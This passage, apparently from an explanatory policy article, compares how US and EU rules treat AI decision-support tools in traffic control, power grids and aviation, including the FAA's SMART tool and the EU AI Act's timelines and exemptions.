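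Airline dispatch has one protection that SMART lacks. US rules make the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning a flight, so two identifiable people have a reason to check the route Flyways suggests. With SMART, specialists can rely on the Command Center to catch a mistake, and the Command Center can rely on local managers, who may assume that both have already checked.

### Legal duties in the United States

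A 2025 White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, lists AI used in traffic control systems as "high-impact", as the lawmakers' letter points out. An agency must test such a system before using it, have someone independent review an assessment of its impact, and train its operators. An agency that decides a listed system isn't high-impact must put that decision in writing. The lawmakers asked the FAA for whichever of these documents it had produced.

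Whether SMART counts as high-impact may depend on how much it influences decisions. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on safety. The FAA could argue that SMART only informs the people who make the decisions. That argument is reasonable while SMART affects four flights a day and three groups of people study each one. It would be much weaker if reviewers had 48 seconds per recommendation, even if the software and official procedure stayed the same.

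### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of electricity among its high-risk uses. The Act is less clear about what counts as a safety component. Its introductory text describes systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. An AI system that warns of overloaded lines probably fits this description, but a dispatch optimizer may not, because the grid can't function without dispatch. A bad dispatch plan could still do more harm than a missed warning.

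The Act also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. So European law, like the American memorandum, gives operators a reason to describe a tool as advisory.

| System | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI safety component in a power grid | High-risk |
| AI for air traffic management | Aviation law, with the Act's requirements taken into account |
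| AI safety component in road traffic management | High-risk |
| Delivery routing | Not listed as such |
| Software that evaluates drivers' performance | High-risk |

The EU regulates AI in aviation through aviation rules because the sector already has a safety regulator. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, but a tool like SMART would not face those requirements directly. This arrangement is sensible because aviation inspectors know more about air traffic than a general AI regulator would. EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

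Using software to plan a delivery driver's route isn't on the Act's high-risk list, but using the same software to judge how well the driver follows the route could be. The Act protects the worker in the second case and leaves the reliability of deliveries to the company.

Companies that supply high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the systems work and make them record events automatically. They also have to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, refuse their output and stop them. Companies that use the systems have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. Six months is short for tracing rare failures. In the UK flight-planning case, for example, the manufacturer had removed the protective check two years before the failure.

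None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for listed uses, including power grids, to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities must eventually make their older systems comply, but a private grid company that installs an AI tool before the deadline and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without meeting the new requirements.
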